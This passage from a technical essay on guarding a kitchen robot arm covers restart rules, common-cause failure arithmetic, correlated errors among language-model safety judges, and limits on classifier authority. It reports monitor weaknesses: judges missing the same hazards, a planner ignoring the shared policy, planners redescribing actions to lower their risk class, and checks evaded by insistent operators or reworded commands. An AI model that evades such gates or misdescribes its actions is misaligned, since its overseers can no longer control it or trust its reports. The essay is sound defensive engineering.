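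When the classifier's verdict returns, it should therefore allow a restart but not start any movement. Under a similar OSHA rule, turning on the power must not make the robot move. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* requires the user to confirm that there is no hazard before releasing the emergency stop button. For some protective stops, Techman Robot lets the installer choose whether the robot resumes automatically or only after someone presses the play button.

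Automatic resumption is reasonable after very short gaps. PaCo-VLA's recovery rule ends when a valid proposal arrives, and requiring a button press every time the model is a fraction of a second late would make the robot impractical. Automatic resumption should be limited to gaps shorter than the time a person needs to notice that the arm has stopped and reach towards it. One second might be a sensible starting point for the kitchen arm, though nobody has established the right value. After a longer stop, a person should restart the robot.

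The person who restarts the arm should be able to see everything within its reach. For the kitchen arm, this should be the owner, using a physical button outside that reach, because a remote operator has only the camera's view. If the arm has touched somebody, the person restarting it should first check that nobody is hurt or trapped.

The planner shouldn't be able to restart the robot, because it proposed the action that the gate blocked. Spoken permission to restart is also risky. Anybody who can play a false warning through a hidden speaker can also play a false all-clear, which is more dangerous because it makes the arm move.

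Pressing the button shouldn't override the classifier either. It should only allow the gate to run the classifier again on a new image. Otherwise an impatient owner could use the button to get around every refusal, much as operators in Alt's experiments got unsafe actions from a planner by insisting. If the classifier is still down, the arm stays where it is, and the owner can switch off the motors and take the mug out of the gripper by hand.

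The old plan may no longer make sense after a restart. An industrial arm can often continue its programmed path because the parts are still in their fixtures, but in a kitchen somebody may have moved the mug or filled it by hand. The planner should check the scene again and propose a new first step, and the gate should discard any permission from before the stop. The first movement should also be slow. OSHA gives a limit of 250 millimetres per second for robots while a person teaches them movements from close by, and the kitchen arm could use the same limit until it finishes its first step.

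OSHA also lists time pressure among the causes of accidents, since people in a hurry to resume work skip checks and overlook one another. A robot arm that prompts its owner to restart it several times while making one pot of tea creates that pressure. The owner may eventually press the button without checking whether anyone's hand is near the kettle.

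## Keeping the classifier independent of the robot's other protections

A content classifier will sometimes approve a pour while a child's hand is near the spout. A light curtain or a limit on the arm's force may still prevent an injury, but only if the fault that caused the classifier's error hasn't disabled that protection too. When one fault makes both fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

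### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a classifier and a light curtain each fail on 1% of demands, where a demand is an occasion when a protection needs to act. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of demands.

If 10% of each protection's failures come from a shared cause, such as a single power supply, that cause disables both on 0.1% of demands. Each protection also fails separately on 0.9% of demands, and these separate failures coincide on 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.0081%, of demands. In total, both protections fail on about 0.11% of demands, eleven times the figure for independent protections.

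Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, β. If each protection fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1%, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both protections fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% |

A third protection on the same power supply would barely help, because supply failures would still disable all three on 0.1% of demands. Halving β to 5% would reduce the rate at which the original two fail together to about 0.06% of demands. Separating a robot's existing protections can therefore help more than adding another.

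### Two computers that watch for people

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot protection that runs on two computers at once. The computers are on or near the robot (an "edge" system), so the protection needs no connection to a remote server.

A language model helps only during design. It reads ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, and helps engineers turn the requirements into a check that ordinary software can run. To keep a person clear of the robot, the check is

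d ≥ v × T + 1.5 × b

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, v is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, T is the time the system needs to detect the person, and b is the robot's braking distance. If v is 2 metres per second, T is 0.058 seconds and b is 20 centimetres, the person has to be at least 42 centimetres away. The robot runs at full speed when people are far away and slows down as they approach. If somebody enters the closest zone, the robot makes a category 1 stop.

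While the robot works, a small neural network finds people in the camera images and conventional code applies the formula. An error in the formula would affect both computers every time. The braking distance is a likely place for an error because it depends on the particular robot, so a general standard can't supply it. However, Huang and colleagues require engineers to verify the language model's output.

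Each computer has its own memory, power supply and watchdog. It also listens for a regular signal from the other computer and measures its voltages. Huang and colleagues caused four kinds of fault and timed the response:

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| The AI processor hangs | 0.002 s | 0.3 s |
| The supply voltage drops | 0.04 s | 40 s |
| The regular signal stops | 0.05 s | 40 s |
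| A sensor fails | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

When one computer fails, the other keeps checking for people while the first restarts, which takes 40 seconds. During that time the robot has no backup, so a second fault could leave it with no protection. A cautious designer would slow the robot down until both computers are running again.

The limit for a failed sensor is two seconds because brief glitches would trigger a shorter one. But a person walking at 1 metre per second covers two metres in that time. The other computer has to protect them, and it can do so only if its own view is clear, but steam from a kettle could block two cameras at once.

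None of the four tests covers the case where one computer reports a person and the other reports an empty floor. Huang and colleagues write that each computer detects inconsistencies in the other, but they don't explain how the robot combines two conflicting answers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe two older systems with a rule for such conflicts. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs stayed too far apart, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures.

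The same disagreement leads to different responses on a train and an aircraft, because a train can wait at a red signal and an aircraft has to keep flying. On the kitchen arm, the gate should treat a disagreement as a missing verdict and start the fallback action for the arm's current state.

### What the timing tests and the ISO claim cover

Huang and colleagues timed 10,000 cycles in three scenes, from capturing the image to deciding whether the person was too close. The cycles averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, and the longest took 58. A 1.5-second verdict from Jev, the default classifier in LEASH, takes about 26 times as long as that longest cycle.

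The reported worst-case time is only the longest time observed in the test. The test's 10,000 cycles take about six minutes, so it could easily have missed a delay that occurs once an hour. The software guards against such delays by ordering an emergency stop when a cycle exceeds its time limit.

A more serious gap is that the paper reports how quickly the network answers but not how often it overlooks a person. If the network doesn't recognize a crouching person, both computers will report an empty floor within 58 milliseconds, and all the fault detection will show that they are working normally.

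Huang and colleagues also tried two tasks closer to a content classifier's work: spotting objects that don't belong in the workspace and abnormal behaviour. They scored the results by the chance that the model rates an abnormal example above a normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average scores were 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, but the score for one set of objects was 0.45. These models ran on a workstation, outside the two-computer system.

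The "ISO-compliant" in the title refers mainly to two parts of ISO 13849-1. In a Category 3 system, a single fault must not disable the protection, and the system should detect the fault by the next time the protection is needed, where that is reasonably practicable. Performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, on average. Huang and colleagues say in their results that the system satisfies Category 3, but in their conclusion they stop short of "claiming full certification" and present the work as a practical path towards it. Their four fault tests are useful evidence about single faults, but the tests can't establish a dangerous-failure rate, and the paper doesn't report one.

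### Programs that fail together

Two identical computers protect against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the software that both run. One obvious remedy is to have different people write the software for each computer. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in an experiment they published in full in 1986.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

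The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, ten times the number expected. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

One of the shared mistakes shows how this happened. The program had to recognize when three points lie on a straight line. The angle at one of the points is then either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on the point, and more than one programmer checked only for 0. They could make this mistake without copying each other because the 180-degree case was easy to overlook. It made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all 37 of those tests.

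Knight and Leveson studied one small program, and they conclude only that systems built from separate versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that separate versions are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

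Programs written by language models also don't fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would give, and less than 30% when a single model wrote all three. Voting still improved reliability, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that found separate versions useful in practice even when they don't fail independently.

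### Language models that miss the same hazards

A designer might hope that two classifiers from different companies would catch each other's mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often this works for checks on AI agents that send commands to other software. One layer of the system consisted of 174 text-matching rules. Four language models acted as judges. The test included 560 commands that the checks should have stopped, and this table gives two of the comparisons:

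| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of the two models missed a command, the other missed it about half the time. The rules missed 12% of the commands that the system paired with them had missed, which is close to the rules' overall miss rate.

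Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers. If two checks miss at a typical rate g and miss together at rate P, the pair counts as ln P / ln g layers. For the two models, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. The rules and one model count as about 2.1, so they gave as much protection as two independent layers would.

The same study shows why testing each check alone can mislead. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%. But the new rules stopped no additional commands in any combination with three of the models, because those models already caught the same commands. A robot's designer should therefore test the whole set of protections on the same hazards and count the hazards that all of them miss.

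The rules did worse on an outside set of commands that they were not designed for, missing 52.9%, and their failures overlapped much more with the models' failures. The experiment used only text, with no robot, and nobody tried to evade the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can word a command so that none of them matches. The results suggest that a light curtain is a better partner for a content classifier than a second content classifier, but nobody has measured how often a light curtain and a content classifier fail together.

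Some of the overlap between models' errors comes from hard cases that almost any judge would get wrong. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the overlap to difficulty, depending on the method. Whatever the cause, the child near the kettle is at risk because both classifiers have approved the pour.

Language models have made similar mistakes in other studies too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had made them. This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting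 errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Tests can reveal that two protections are dependent, but proving that they are independent is very hard. To show with 95% confidence that two protections fail together on fewer than 0.01% of demands, a designer needs about 30,000 realistic demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required where lives depend on software. The designer therefore has to look directly for shared causes of failure.

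### A gate for plans and a gate for movements

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different arrangement, in which each check looks for a separate kind of danger. A "decision gate" reviews the robot's plans. It might reject a plan to put a hot pan on a wooden surface, or ask the user to clarify an instruction. An "action gate" reviews motor commands and changes any that would cause a collision or exceed a physical limit. The paper argues for this design but doesn't test it.

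The two gates cover more hazards than either would alone, but they often can't back each other up. If the decision gate approves lowering a phone into water, the action gate won't stop it. The robot has only one protection against that hazard, so a 1% failure rate in the decision gate remains 1% overall. Multiplying the gates' failure rates makes sense only for hazards that both can detect, which might include a hand near the spout.

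Kim and colleagues want the checks to be separate from the model they check, with no shared parameters or training objectives and as little shared training data as possible. They concede that this is hard to achieve, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data.

They also want the gates to coordinate, and give an example that could involve the kitchen arm. A robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot frozen with the pan in its gripper. With coordination, the system marks out a space around the child that the robot must not enter. The radius of this space might be 1 metre because the pan is hot, instead of 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision. If the action gate can keep the robot outside that space, the decision gate lets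 the robot continue slowly by another route until it can put the pan down.

This is a better response than freezing, but it makes the gates less independent. The decision gate now approves because the action gate reports that it can keep the robot a metre from the child. If the action gate has the child's position wrong, both gates fail. The trade-off is probably worth it for a robot with a hot pan, as long as the designer stops counting the gates as two independent protections against that accident.

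Coordination also helps when verdicts are slow. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate make the robot more cautious until the decision gate returns its verdict.

### Six things that protections can share

"Independent" can mean several things, and a classifier may be independent of a protection in one respect but not in another. These are the main ones for the kitchen arm:

| Shared part | How one fault could defeat two protections | How to separate them |
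|---|---|---|
| Power and computing | The classifier's software uses up the memory of the computer that also enforces the force limit | Enforce the force limit on a separate controller with its own supply |
| Network | The connection that carries verdicts also carries the emergency stop signal | Wire the stop button directly to the arm |
| Sensor inputs | Steam hides a hand from the only camera | Add a light curtain or a force sensor |
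| Model family | The planner and the classifier come from one model and overlook the same hazard | Use another developer's model, and conventional rules wherever a rule will do |
| Written policy | The policy's author never thought of the hazard | Have somebody else set the physical limits from a separate study of the hazards |
| Authority | A mistaken "safe" verdict cancels a stop | Let the classifier only withhold permission |

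Some of these separations can disappear even if nobody changes the design. In Yang's experiment, one set of requests used a model name that should have meant Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. If a robot's gateway switches to a backup in the same way, the planner and the classifier could end up on the same model during a busy hour.

### LEASH and its shared policy

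LEASH, the system of three gates that recheck permission before a robot acts, does well on some of these six parts and poorly on others. The planner and the gates all call remote models, so losing the internet connection disables all of them. Jev comes from a different company than the planners, but all three gates use it, so a hazard it doesn't detect could get past every gate.

The planner and the gates also depend on the same colour images. On the physical arm, with GPT-6 Astra as the planner, Jev decided correctly at the task gate 73% of the time, down from 81% in simulation. Zhu and colleagues think the likely cause is the poorer quality of real camera images, which would also affect the planner. But the physical test had only about 15 such decisions, so the drop could be due to chance.

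The shared policy looks like a mistake if the aim is independence, because any hazard it omits is missing from both the planner's rules and the gates' rules. For example, none of its 13 rules mentions chemicals that react with each other, such as the cleaning products in Sun and colleagues' tests, although a general rule about harmful exposure might cover them.

There is still a good case for sharing the policy with the planner. A planner that has the rules can plan within them, so the gates have fewer dangerous proposals to catch. Suppose a gate misses 5% of dangerous proposals. If the planner makes 100 of them, about five get through. If sharing the policy reduces that 100 to ten, an average of 0.5 get through with the same gate. The planner also wastes less time on proposals that the gates would refuse.

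LEASH's results support this. With Jev, the task gate stopped only about half of the harmful requests in simulation, but the planners GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused all the others. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes ignored the policy, and 13 of its unsafe actions got past the action gate, so the benefit depends on the planner following instructions.

Sharing the policy is therefore sensible, as long as the robot also has protections that don't depend on it. A force limit, for example, works even if nobody wrote a rule about hands. LEASH also tells its planner that "hardware stops" still apply whatever the gates permit.

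### One-way authority

A content classifier should be able to withhold permission for an action but never to cancel or reset an emergency stop. That way, it can add to the restrictions imposed by the robot's other protections but can't remove any.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an emergency stop fails once in 100,000 demands, and a classifier wrongly returns "safe" once in 100. If the classifier can only withhold permission, the stop still fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. If a "safe" verdict can cancel the stop, the arm keeps moving when it shouldn't on

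0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.01

or about 1%, of demands. Connecting the classifier in this way makes the emergency stop a thousand times less reliable.

The same principle applies to less drastic protections:

| The classifier may | The classifier may not |
|---|---|
| Withhold permission for the next action | Cancel or reset an emergency stop |
| Make the arm move more slowly | Raise a speed or force limit |
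| Widen the clear space around a person | Narrow that space below the engineers' minimum |
| Refuse a task that the sensors would allow | Ignore a light curtain |

In the hot pan example, this principle allows widening the clear space from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, but not shrinking it to 0.1 metres when the classifier labels the pan as cold.

The classifier should not be able to override a light curtain, even to reduce false alarms. A light curtain reacts to a sleeve or a tea towel in the same way as to a hand, and Huang and colleagues criticize conventional sensors for needless stops of this kind. A classifier that can distinguish these objects could keep the arm moving, but it would also keep the arm moving when it misclassified a hand as a tea towel, which is the accident the light curtain is meant to prevent. Moving the curtain or the work area is a safer way to reduce false alarms.

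People sometimes need to switch off an interlock, for example to repair the robot. Chepuri and Srivastava's AuthGuard-R carries out an ordinary action only if two gates accept it, and they suggest that disabling an interlock may require approval from several authorized parties. A classifier's "safe" verdict should not count as one of those approvals. AuthGuard-R also prevents the planner from lowering an action's risk class by describing the action differently.

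The classifier must not be able to block the fallback action, but the force limit and the emergency stop still apply to that action.

Wiring matters more than a written rule that the classifier must not reset the emergency stop. If the classifier's computer has no connection to the reset circuit, a software error can't enable the classifier to reset the stop. An engineer can check this by making the classifier return "safe" continuously, pressing the emergency stop, and confirming that the arm stays stopped.

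### Could a content classifier be a safety function?

In machine safety, a safety function is one whose failure can increase the risk of injury. If a robot relies on a classifier to keep boiling water away from a child, the classifier is performing a safety function, whatever the manufacturer calls it, though it may not perform it well enough.

ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, grades safety functions from performance level a, the least reliable, to level e. Suppose the kitchen arm meets one dangerous situation an hour and its classifier misses 1% of them. That is one dangerous failure every 100 hours, while level d requires fewer than one every million hours. The comparison is loose, because the standard's failure rates mainly describe faulty equipment, and it handles design errors through rules for developing and testing the system. A classifier that gives a wrong answer on working equipment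 fits neither part well, but a 10,000-fold gap is too large for that to matter much.

The standard also requires designers of two-channel systems to score their precautions against common-cause failures. These precautions include separating the cables and using different technologies, and the total must be at least 65 points out of 100. A design with two identical computers running the same network gets no points for using different technologies.

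**ISO 10218** covers industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for its installation. It specifies which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be. It excludes consumer products, so it would apply to an arm in a factory but not to one that a family buys for its kitchen. ISO 13482, which SafeGate drew on for its hazard categories, is closer to home use.

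EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is binding, whereas ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. It is due to replace the existing Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its definition of safety components includes software. An outside body must assess any safety component that has "self-evolving behaviour" and uses machine learning to perform a safety function. It is debatable whether this covers a classifier whose training ended before the robot went on sale. The regulation also requires the control system of a self-evolving machine to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.

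A content classifier could therefore legally count as a safety function, but today's classifiers are far too unreliable to be the only protection against serious injury. The designer should first make the arm acceptably safe around people without the classifier, using force limits, a light curtain and a working fallback. The risk assessment should assume that the classifier prevents no harm. The classifier then reduces the remaining risk.

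That approach works for hazards that conventional devices can detect. A light curtain can't detect that two cleaning products will react, so for some hazards the classifier may be the only check. The owner may accept relying on it alone if the possible harm is a ruined phone, but if the harm is poisonous gas, the designer should keep the arm from handling cleaning products, for example by having it pick up only containers on an approved list.
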